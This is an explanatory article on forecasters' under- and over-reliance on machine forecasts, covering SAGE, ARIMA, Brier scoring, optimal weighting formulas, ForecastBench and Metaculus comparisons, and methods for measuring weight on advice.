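# Reliance on automated forecasts: why forecasters trust them too little or too much, and whether short training helps

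## Automated forecasts and the two ways to misuse them

An automated forecast, or machine forecast, is a probability or other number that a statistical model or AI system produces without a person adjusting it. Professional and tournament forecasters now often see one before they settle on their own forecast, and they have to decide how far to move toward it. Hybrid forecasting systems combine human and machine forecasts using a person's judgment, a formula, or both.

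In the autumn of 2019, users of one such system, SAGE, were asked what gasoline would cost in the Nairobi market that November. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the question and describes the page on which it appeared. The question was open from 4 September to 29 November and was to be settled by a price series from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which monitors food insecurity around the world. Below the question and these rules, a SAGE page could show a chart of past values and, for two of the three groups of users, a machine forecast of future values. SAGE had suitable data for only 177 of the 398 questions in the 2019 trial. Further down, users entered a probability for each possible answer on a slider, with a total of 100%. At the bottom, they could write down their reasons and read other people's.

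Users answered questions about prices by spreading 100 points of probability over a few ranges. *SAGE* (Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example about Japan's Nikkei share index, with the ranges below 20,550, from 20,550 to 21,750, and above 21,750.

A user who followed the Kenyan news had information that the chart lacked. Kenya's energy regulator resets pump prices in the middle of each month. In September 2019 petrol cost Sh112.81 a litre in Nairobi. The October price fell to Sh108.05, although people had expected a rise after drones struck two large Saudi oil facilities. According to The Star's *Petrol price down by Sh4.76 in latest review* (2019), the price fell because the cost of imported petrol had dropped by 7.66% between August and September. The new price held until 14 November, so from mid-October a newspaper reader already knew the regulated price for the first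 half of November, the month being forecast.

On 14 November the regulator raised the pump price of petrol to Sh110.59. Kivuva (2019), in *Fuel prices rise as taxes, levies, crude cost go up*, attributed the rise partly to increases in two charges on imports, from 2% to 3.5% and from 1.5% to 2%. The cost of the imported petrol had risen by only 0.86%, while the pump price rose by about 2.4%. These are the regulator's prices, and the figure that settled the question could differ from them. A chart of past prices could not show the new charges. On the other hand, a reader who had raised their forecast in September because of the Saudi attack would have seen the price fall a month later.

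### What produces an automated forecast

The standard machine forecast in SAGE came from a time-series model, a formula that extends the patterns in a variable's own past. The type was ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, work through a simple version:

next value = c + φ × (latest value) + θ × (latest error)

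Here c, φ and θ are fixed numbers that software estimates from the past data, and the latest error is the latest value minus the model's forecast for it. As an invented example, let c be 22, φ 0.8 and θ 0.3. If petrol cost 108 shillings this month and the model had forecast 110, the error is −2, and the forecast for next month is 22 + 86.4 − 0.6 = 107.8 shillings. When a series drifts up or down over time, the model uses month-to-month changes instead of levels, which is what "integrated" refers to.

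The same equations give the typical size of the errors, which is larger for forecasts further ahead. Software can use this to calculate a probability for each answer. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is 3 shillings and the errors follow a bell curve, a forecast of 107.8 gives a probability of about 18% to a price below 105, 59% to a price between 105 and 110, and 23% to a price above 110.

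In SAGE, all of this ran automatically. Beger and Ward (2018), in *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, describe the software they built for an earlier trial in 2018. The software matched a question to a data series by its title, chose the form of the ARIMA model, worked out how far ahead to forecast and converted the result into probabilities for the answers. The trials' rules barred the team from tuning a model by hand for a particular question.

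*ARIMA models*, a chapter of a standard online textbook from OTexts, calls ARIMA and exponential smoothing the two most widely used approaches to forecasting a data series. Exponential smoothing describes the trend and seasonal patterns in the data. Statisticians can also add outside variables to an ARIMA model, train a neural network on the series, or average several models. For questions without a data series, such as whether Pakistan would take part in a military attack by a certain date, Morstatter and colleagues used a base rate, which is how often similar events had occurred in the past.

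An AI forecaster that uses a language model works from text: the question, the rules for settling it and, in most current systems, news reports that it finds by searching. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. In the experiments of *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), the prompt instructed each model to act as an experienced forecaster, give reasons for and against its estimate, and consider base rates and comparable past events. *Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts that another group combined news searches with structured reasoning in 2024. Some developers now also train the model itself on forecasting questions, as in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025).

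The specialised systems of 2026 usually combine a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a scaffold, a program that uses prompts and tools to lead the model through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). People can also ask a general model directly, though *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems. The best specialised systems are now so close to professional forecasters that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no statistically significant gap.

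The two kinds of machine pose different problems for the person adjusting the forecast. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* restates the usual case for hybrid forecasting, that people can use context missing from the model's data, while models can learn from more data than a person could take in. That fits the Nairobi question well, because the ARIMA model had past prices, the user had the newspaper, and the user could tell the two apart. A language model's forecast may already draw on the same newspaper, which makes it harder for users to tell whether their own reasons add anything to it.

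### How the Brier score works

SAGE scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probabilities and what happened. For each possible answer, take the probability that the forecaster gave it and subtract 1 if the answer came true or 0 if it did not. Square each result and add up the squares:

Brier score = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the probability for answer i and oᵢ is 1 or 0. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and 100% on an answer that turns out wrong scores 2.

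If a forecaster gives 70% to "yes" and 30% to "no", and the answer is yes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If the answer is no, it is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. Someone who says 50% gets 0.5 either way. Spreading the probability evenly over more answers gives a worse score, about 0.67 with three answers and 0.8 with five. Some publications count only one of the two squares on a yes-or-no question, which halves every score, so scores from different publications can be compared directly only if they use the same scale.

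Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If they say 90% to look decisive, they score 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, which gives a worse expected score of 0.50.

The plain formula ignores the order of the price bands. Suppose two forecasters both gave 23% to the top band, which came true. The first put 59% on the middle band and 18% on the bottom, while the second put 18% on the middle and 59% on the bottom. Both score 0.97, although the first was closer. SAGE therefore scored ordered answers with a variant that scores each dividing line separately (above or below 105, above or below 110) and averages the results. This gives the first forecaster 0.63 and the second 0.94.

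### The weight on the machine

To say that someone trusts a machine forecast too much or too little, one needs a measure of how much they used it. Let a forecaster's own view be 40% and the machine forecast 70%. After seeing it, the forecaster answers 46%. They have moved 6 points out of a possible 30, so the weight on the machine, w, is 6/30 = 0.2. In general:

final forecast = (1 − w) × own view + w × machine forecast

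At w = 0 the person has ignored the machine, and at w = 1 they have copied it. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) uses the same mixture for SAGE's users, but expresses it using the weight people keep on their own view. If the person and the machine initially agree, every weight gives the same final forecast, so we cannot calculate w.

A weight of 0.2 is neither good nor bad in itself. It depends on what the forecaster could have known about the two sources.

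### Under-reliance and over-reliance

Under-reliance means giving a machine forecast less weight than the information available at the time justifies, and over-reliance means giving it more. Neither definition depends on how the event turned out.

Suppose that events to which the machine gives 70% have happened 70% of the time, and that the forecaster who answered 46% had no relevant information beyond what the machine used. The right answer was then 70%, and 46% was under-reliance. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster scores 0.42 and anyone who copied the machine scores 0.98, where lower is better. The under-reliant forecaster will look wise in this way in three cases out of ten. Over many such questions, though, answering 46% gives an average score of 0.54, while answering 70% gives 0.42.

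Likewise, a SAGE user relies too much on a model of past prices if they read on 14 November that petrol in Nairobi will now cost Sh110.59 but leave the sliders where the model had put them, with most of the probability on a band that ends at 110. This would still be over-reliance if the official figure later came in at 109. The September reader who expected more expensive petrol was not necessarily wrong to depart from the chart, because the attack had knocked out about 5% of the world's oil production and a forecaster could reasonably give that some weight.

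Abeliuk and colleagues describe a question from SAGE about the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar on 29 June 2018. Early on, users gave similar answers whether or not they could see a machine forecast. Over time, those who couldn't see it shifted toward the correct option, while those who could stayed closer to the machine's forecast. This looks like over-reliance, but one question isn't enough to tell. If the machine was more accurate on most similar questions, staying close to it may have been a sensible policy that happened to fail here. To judge whether forecasters trust a machine too much or too little, someone running a forecasting programme needs many questions and a record of what people could know when they answered.

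One person can also make both errors in the same week, dismissing a good automated forecast of an interest rate and then copying a poor one about an election. The average weight they give to automated forecasts may still look about right. Telling forecasters to trust the machine more will reduce the first error but add to the second, so they have to learn to tell good automated forecasts from poor ones.

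The US government paid for research on this problem. In August 2017 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a programme of several years to improve forecasts of elections, conflicts, disease outbreaks and economic indicators by combining people and machines (IARPA 2017). The programme's page, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, lists methods for training forecasters to weigh human and machine judgments among the outcomes that would count as success. A team led from the University of Southern California entered SAGE. To prevent users from trusting automated forecasts too little or too much, its designers trained them for about half an hour to evaluate several sources of information and combine them into one forecast.

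## Working out how much weight a machine forecast deserves

To judge whether a forecaster gives a machine's forecast too much or too little weight, we need to know how much weight it deserves. The best evidence for this is the record of past errors.

### The best weight for two forecasts

When a person and a machine both forecast a number, such as a price, s_h is the typical size of the person's errors and s_m is the typical size of the machine's. Both are standard deviations, like the 3 shillings in the petrol example. We assume for now that neither forecasts too high or too low on average. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall in step.

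The final forecast's error mixes the two errors in the proportions 1 − w and w, so its average squared error is

V = (1 − w)²·s_h² + w²·s_m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_m

The best w is the one that makes V smallest. At that point the slope of V is zero:

−2(1 − w)·s_h² + 2w·s_m² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·s_h·s_m = 0

Solving for w gives

w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_m) / (s_h² + s_m² − 2r·s_h·s_m)

Suppose a forecaster's typical error is 10 shillings, the machine's is 8, and the errors are unrelated. The best weight on the machine's forecast is then w = 10²/(10² + 8²) = 100/164 = 0.61. The combined forecast has a typical error of 6.2 shillings, less than either source alone, because the errors partly cancel. Someone who moves only 14% of the way toward the machine's forecast has a typical error of 8.7 shillings and would do better to copy the machine.

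A forecaster can do well without finding the exact best weight. A plain average of the two forecasts has a typical error of 6.4, almost as low as the best possible. Any weight on the machine from about 0.22 to 1 does at least as well as the machine alone. The largest errors in this example come from giving the machine almost no weight.

If the person and the machine rely on some of the same information, so that r = 0.5, the best weight on the machine rises to 60/84 = 0.71 and the combined error rises to 7.6. Although the machine is no more accurate than before, its forecast deserves more weight because the person's view now adds less independent information.

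If the machine's typical error is 5 and r is still 0.5, then w = 75/75 = 1. The best policy is then to copy the machine, because the person's forecast adds nothing to it, even though it contains real information. In general, the weight reaches 1 when r equals s_m/s_h and exceeds 1 when r is higher. With r = 0.7 it is 1.18, so if the person forecasts 115 and the machine forecasts 110, the best forecast is about 109. Few programmes know r well enough to use weights above 1, so it is safer to stop at 1. Likewise, the machine should get no weight if r is at or above s_h/s_m.

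### Where the formula can go wrong

The formula assumes unbiased forecasts. If the machine in the first example forecasts 6 shillings too high on average, its average squared error rises from 64 to 100 and the best weight drops from 0.61 to 0.5. Someone who notices the bias can subtract 6 shillings from each machine forecast and go back to a weight of 0.61.

The true spreads are also unknown, and a standard deviation estimated from 20 past questions can easily be off by 16%. If the errors in the two estimates are in opposite directions, the calculated weight could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75. Because the curve is so flat, using either of those weights would raise the typical error only from 6.2 to about 6.5.

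A bigger problem is that a machine's accuracy varies from question to question. Suppose its typical error is 4 on questions with a long data series and 12 on the rest, while the person's is 10 on both and the errors are unrelated. The best weight for the machine's forecast is then 0.86 on the first kind and 0.41 on the second. A forecaster who uses the best single weight for all questions, 0.56, has a typical error of 6.7. Adjusting the weight to the question, which is called selective reliance, lowers that error to 6.0.

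Finally, a weight based on past errors doesn't account for a fact that only the person has. On 14 November 2019, a reader of the Kenyan news learned the new pump price of petrol. If the news cut the reader's typical error to 1 shilling while the model's stayed at 3, the model deserved a weight of 0.1 that day, regardless of what it had deserved the week before.

### Estimating the weight from a record of probabilities

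Most tournament questions ask for probabilities, where the typical error is harder to see, because the event either happens or doesn't. A forecast of 70% is "wrong" by 30 or 70 points even if 70% was the best possible answer. Both sources share this unavoidable error, so r is usually high. It is simpler to ask which weight would have given the best Brier score on past questions:

w = Σ (machine − own view) × (outcome − own view) / Σ (machine − own view)²

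This is the same formula, worked out directly from the record. Here is an invented record of four questions:

| Own view | Machine | Outcome | Machine − own | Outcome − own | Product | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

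The products add up to 0.21 and the squared gaps to 0.36, so w = 0.58.

Four questions are far too few to estimate the weight w. If the person's and the machine's forecasts typically differ by 0.3 and the combined forecast typically misses by 0.4, it takes about 180 questions to bring the standard error of w down to 0.1. If they typically differ by only 0.15, it takes about 700. People also have to record their own forecast before they see the machine's, and the record used to estimate w should include only forecasts made before the one being judged.

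Few forecasting programmes have one machine's forecasts on hundreds of questions, and by the time they do, the developer may have replaced the machine. Public comparisons of AI and human forecasters are the obvious substitute for such a record.

### How AI forecasters score on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, the top few per cent of forecasters in tournaments. Each round has 500 questions about future events. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from data series such as share prices, economic indicators and armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For these, forecasters see the market's probability as it stood ten days before the deadline. Developers may give their systems search tools or extra training, or use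 several models at once.

The benchmark's index is (1 − √B) × 100, where B is the average squared error, counting one square per yes-or-no question. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always says 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported these scores in October:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 |
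| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| General language models without special tuning | just over 61 |

A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't. Harford notes that this is much better than guessing and much worse than perfect foresight.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered only newer questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market's price on the day forecasts were due. This rewards forecasters for beating the market rather than for getting easy questions.

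In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. For the others it was between 0.14 and 0.16. These p-values can't prove equality, since a test with too few questions could also miss a real difference, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. But Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events. The institute had expected people to keep an advantage on such events for longer.

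*AIA Forecaster* had reported parity on ForecastBench in November 2025, but its developers ran the system on questions that had already been settled, where search results can leak information about the answers. The 2026 entrants had to forecast before the events happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected from results up to October 2025 that overall parity would come in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Overall parity came about four months earlier than the central estimate.

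### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied within days with *Not So Fast* (2026). The reply argues that AI systems, which keep improving, have caught up with two-year-old forecasts by people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. The institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

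The comparison also favours the humans because their score comes from the median forecast of 39 superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *how well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member, so a fair comparison would use a crowd of AI systems. This objection is weaker for Cassi, whose system already combines several models.

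Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes another doubt that superforecasters raised in a survey. The benchmark tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

The most serious doubt is whether a machine forecast merely copies the market price. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A system that repeats the price will look skilled, because prices are good forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that submitting the displayed price would have scored about 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than that. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

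Dominus also compared 527 entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the displayed price. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. Cassi and the superforecaster median were more accurate, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Neither result is significant after correcting for 527 tests, but others had singled out these two forecasters before the analysis, so the uncorrected p-values deserve some weight.

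Nobody can beat a price by copying it, so copying is a poor explanation of Cassi's score, but it may explain much of how weaker systems score. The institute runs its own basic models with and without the price, and Dominus found that they scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, the latter barely better than always saying 50%. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, reached a similar conclusion about leading general models and found that superforecasters added far more information. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

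Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that shows the same pattern in forecasts of US Federal Reserve decisions. The AI system only matched the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better. About a week before the September 2025 meeting, their forecast of a cut was holding at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s. The sample is small, though, because the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' forecasts.

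Copying affects how much weight a machine forecast deserves through r. A forecaster who has already moved toward the market price, and then moves toward a machine forecast that copies it, counts the price twice. Even a very accurate machine may therefore add little.

### Live tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids both the old human baseline and part of the copying problem. It asks ten professional forecasters, its Pros, and a large field of AI systems the same questions in the same season, and hides the Pros' forecasts from the machines. It then compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best AI systems, which it picks using other questions. A score of 0 means a draw, and a negative score means that the Pros were more accurate. Wilson gives the series up to the latest result, published on 1 December 2026:

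| Season | AI team against Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus based the spring figure on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros scored higher on 64% of the questions, but the AI team won many of its questions by larger margins. According to Wilson, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every AI system in spring, and four did in summer.

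Results in the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems compete individually, suggest the same conclusion. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer Cup. De Neufville works with one of the AI firms, but likens these results to exhibition matches. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part.

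The live results suggest that the ForecastBench finding is not just an effect of its old baseline. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best groups of human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions. This isn't true of AI systems in general. In the summer tournament, the combined forecast of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the Pros, so a programme needs to know which system's forecasts it is showing its forecasters.

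### What this does to the weight

If two sources are equally accurate, the formula gives w = 0.5 for any correlation below 1. A panel of superforecasters should therefore move about halfway toward the forecast of one of the best AI systems, unless it has a reason to think the question is unusual.

Most forecasters are less accurate than such a panel, so they should give the machine forecast more weight. Taking the ForecastBench scores at face value, ordinary people have a typical error of 37.2 points and the best AI system has one of 31.2. The machine forecast should then get a weight of 0.67 if r = 0.5 and 0.78 if r = 0.7. If r is 0.84 or higher, the ordinary forecaster should copy it. These weights are rough because the groups answered different questions, but all are well above one half.

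The same behaviour can therefore be over-reliance on one machine and under-reliance on another. Suppose a forecaster has a typical error of 10, always moves 40% of the way towards the machine's forecast, and makes errors unrelated to the machine's. In 2019 the machine is a time-series model with a typical error of 20 on the same questions. It deserves a weight of 0.2, so the forecaster relies on it too much. In 2026 the machine is an AI system with a typical error of 8. It deserves a weight of 0.61, so the forecaster now relies on it too little.

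An AI system does not always deserve more weight than an ARIMA model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIMA as a strong baseline that takes little computation for numerical series, and finds no firm evidence that language models extend such series more accurately than specialised models do. In one experiment it cites, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Language models help most when the past data doesn't yet reflect the relevant information, as with the new charges on Kenyan petrol imports.

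The evidence on other types of question is thinner. In the spring tournament, the AI team did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though Metaculus warns that the samples are small. In July, Alexander guessed that AI systems were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better elsewhere. A test about a year ago found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions (how likely one event is if another happens) than at ordinary ones, and in November experts told Alexander that they still thought top superforecasters were better. Both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026, though that summer leading forecasters of both kinds had given this only a 5% chance of happening that year.

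Any estimate of the right weight also goes out of date quickly because machines improve. In a survey published in February 2026 and summarised by Good Judgment, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. By October 2026 the best system was a tenth of a point short of that score. A programme that estimates w from two years of records will average today's machine with much weaker ones and set the weight too low. If it uses only the last few months, it may have too few questions. The programme could build up a record faster by running the current machine on each new question, even when no forecaster will see the result.

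## Measuring how much weight forecasters give the machine

A programme that knows roughly how much weight a machine forecast deserves still has to measure how much its forecasters give it. It can ask people for a forecast before and after they see the machine's, ask them which source they prefer, or compare people who see the machine forecast with people who don't. The choice of method matters because different methods can produce different results for the same forecasters.

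### Forecasts before and after

The most direct method is to ask for a forecast, show the machine's, and ask again. The weight is then

w = (second forecast − first forecast) / (machine forecast − first forecast)

Psychologists call this measure the weight of advice and have mostly used it with human advisers. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, such experiments typically report a mean of 0.3, so people usually favour their own judgment. The second forecast has to follow straight after the first, because if a week passes, the forecaster may have changed it in response to the news rather than the machine's advice.

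The ratio has no value when the first forecast matches the machine's. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, an experiment on how patients with schizophrenia take advice, excluded 2.33% of answers for this reason. Near-agreement does more damage, since the ratio still exists but means very little. In this invented example, the forecaster moves a fifth of the way toward the machine twice, and then changes a 50 to a 55 for some unrelated reason:

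| First forecast | Machine | Second forecast | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 46% | 0.2 |
| 60% | 30% | 54% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 51% | 55% | 5 |

The mean weight is 1.8, which would suggest that this cautious person regularly overshoots the machine's forecast.

Researchers therefore keep the ratio between 0 and 1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, in which people estimated distances between cities, set every value above 1 to 1. It describes this as common practice and reports that people overshoot the advice in about 6% of cases in the literature. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* dropped the 3% of cases outside the range and a further 2% in which the advice matched the first answer. In the example above, capping out-of-range values gives a mean of 0.47 and dropping them gives 0.2, so the choice can more than double the mean.

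Counting negative weights as 0 also creates a bias. If a forecaster ignores the machine but their second answer shifts slightly by chance, a shift toward the machine's forecast counts as positive weight and a shift away counts as zero, so the average comes out above zero. Some researchers use absolute distances in the formula, which makes the bias worse because a move away from the advice can then look like a move toward it, unless such cases are removed.

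It is better to pool the questions before dividing:

w = Σ (second − first) × (machine − first) / Σ (machine − first)²

This formula gives 0.20 in the example, because a question on which the two forecasts differ by one point now has almost no effect on the result. It is the same formula as for the deserved weight in the previous section, with the second forecast in place of the outcome. A programme can therefore calculate both weights from the same questions and compare them. If the record supports a weight of 0.58 and forecasters give 0.20, they are relying on the machine too little, provided there are enough questions to make the 0.58 reliable.

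Forecasters with the same mean weight can have very different habits. With a mean of 0.3, one forecaster may move 30% of the way towards the machine's forecast on every question, while another copies it on three questions out of ten and ignores it on the rest. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed data from three studies of advice-taking and found in each that weights cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. In his model, people first decide whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then work out how far to move. A forecaster who alternates between copying and ignoring the machine could be very good at selective reliance or choosing at random. To tell which, a programme has to check whether the machine does better on the questions where the person copies it.

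A machine's forecast can influence a forecaster even when its measured weight is zero. Schultze and colleagues (2015) found that people were much more likely to keep their first answer when the advice was close to it, but that such advice made them more confident. A forecaster who expects petrol to cost 108 shillings and sees a machine forecast of 109 may leave the figure alone and feel surer of it. This added confidence shows up only if the programme also asks for a range or for probabilities of different prices.

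A more basic problem with asking twice is that forecasters have to form a view before they see the machine's number. Someone who has just written down 40% may want to defend it. In everyday use, forecasters often see the machine's number before they have a view of their own, and they could then give it quite a different weight.

### What people say they prefer

Surveys are a poor guide to what forecasters do, though they are cheaper to run. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events and could revise their answers after receiving advice. Participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they preferred hybrid advice combining the two on both subjects. These preferences did not affect how persuasive they found advice from each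 source. Persuasiveness depended on how far the advice was from their first forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two experiments on advice that forecasters asked for. They had to choose an adviser before seeing any advice. They tended to choose the hybrid human–algorithm adviser when it was available, but revised their forecasts in the same way whichever source they had chosen. Offering the hybrid didn't make them more accurate. Charging for advice made them ask for it more selectively, and they gained more accuracy when they did ask.

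Asking forecasters what they prefer and measuring how they use advice may have produced opposite conclusions about the same question. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets describe a conflict in earlier research. When people forecast from a set of clues, they preferred algorithms until they received feedback on outcomes, and then preferred human judgment. Studies of forecasting from a data series found the reverse. Harvey and De Baets point out that the first group of studies asked about preferences while the second measured how people used advice, and that this difference could explain the conflict.

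A preference only ranks the sources of advice. Someone who would give a human adviser a weight of 0.32 and a machine 0.30 prefers the human but treats the two almost identically. Surveys of preference may help predict which tool forecasters will open when they have a choice, but not how far they will then revise their forecasts towards the tool's.

### Comparing groups with and without the machine

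SAGE showed the machine forecast on the page where users entered their own, so there was no record of what they would have forecast without seeing it. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated this from a control group, who saw the same questions and charts of past values but no machine forecast.

Abeliuk and colleagues' data come from the programme's first season, in 2018, since the question about the South Korean won closed that June and the participants were unpaid. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, report that volunteers forecast 188 questions in the first season, between March and November 2018, and that the second, from April to November 2019, used paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The SAGE training appears in Benjamin and colleagues' report on the second season. Abeliuk and colleagues mention no training for their users and suggest developing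 it in future. Their results therefore describe what people did, apparently without training, and are not evidence about whether the training worked.

The method estimates α, the weight people keep on their own view, so the weight they give the machine's forecast is w = 1 − α. Suppose the control group's forecasts average 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the machine's forecast is 70%. If everyone who sees the machine's forecast keeps a weight of 0.86 on their own view, their forecasts should average 0.86 × 40 + 0.14 × 70 = 44.2%. The standard deviation should shrink to 0.86 × 20 = 17.2 points, because everyone moves 14% of the way toward 70%. The method finds the value of α that best fits both the change in the average and the change in the standard deviation.

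Abeliuk and colleagues did this separately for each question and for successive periods, each lasting a week or a quarter of the question's duration, whichever was longer. They also split users into a more skilled half and a less skilled half, based on their accuracy on 126 other questions that had no chart or machine forecast. Each half had its own control group.

Any single estimate from this method is very noisy. In the example above, with four forecasts in each group, the minimum the researchers accepted, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 14 points. The machine's forecast is only 30 points from the control group's average, so an estimate of w from the averages alone would have a standard error of about 0.47. With 50 forecasts in each group, it would still be 0.13. The method can give a useful average over many questions, but it can't show how a particular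 group treated a particular forecast.

### The average weight in SAGE

The average α was 0.86, so users gave the machine a weight of about 0.14. Most estimates of α were close to 1.

The spread of the forecasts offers a rough check. The paper reports an average variance of 0.073 for users who saw the machine's forecasts and 0.052 for those who did not. These labels must be swapped, since users who saw the machine's forecasts must have the smaller variance under the paper's own model, and the same sentence describes the change as a decrease. If seeing the machine's forecasts multiplies the variance by α², then α = √(0.052/0.073) = 0.84, which gives w = 1 − α = 0.16.

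The check isn't independent, because the researchers fitted α to the same spread. It also assumes that everyone moves by the same fraction. If some users copied the machine and the rest ignored it, at least 29% must have copied it for the variance to fall this much, and the average weight would be at least 0.29. That many copiers should also have moved the group's average forecast further than a weight of 0.14 allows, so copying probably doesn't explain all of the fall. But Himmelstein found clusters of weights at 0 and 1, which is a reason to doubt that the typical SAGE user always moved 14% of the way toward the machine's forecast.

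### When users gave it more

Abeliuk and colleagues ran regressions on 526 estimates of α to find out what raised or lowered the weight. The baseline α was 0.85 for skilled users and 0.93 for less skilled ones, so skilled users gave the machine about twice as much weight (0.15 against 0.07). The table gives the other results of the basic regression, with signs reversed to show the change in w. Every figure after the first row is for a change of one standard deviation.

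| Circumstance | Change in weight on the machine |
|---|---|
| Machine supports the group's view | +0.058 |
| Machine forecast further from the group's view | +0.060 |
| Machine more helpful on this question | +0.031 |
| Better past record of the machine | +0.021 |
| Harder question | −0.021 (weak evidence) |
| More disagreement within the control group | +0.011 (not significant) |

If a group gives an answer 70%, a machine forecast of 80% counts as supporting the group's view, but one of 65% does not, even though 65% is closer. Users gave the machine the most weight when its forecast favoured the same answer as they did and gave it a much higher probability. This is risky because a machine forecast that agrees with a mistaken group will make the mistake worse.

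The machine counts as "helpful" on a question if it scored better than a large share of the control group. Among skilled users, the weight given to the machine rose by 0.046 for each standard deviation of helpfulness. Among less skilled users it rose by 0.015, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that only the best forecasters recognise when the machine will help. They report that the effect is about four times as large for skilled users, though the estimates in their table differ by a factor of about three. The gap between the two effects is 0.031 and, if the estimates are independent, its standard error is about 0.018, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time. Skilled users were also only slightly selective in relying on the machine. One who normally gave it a weight of 0.15 gave it about 0.20 when it was one standard deviation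 more helpful than usual.

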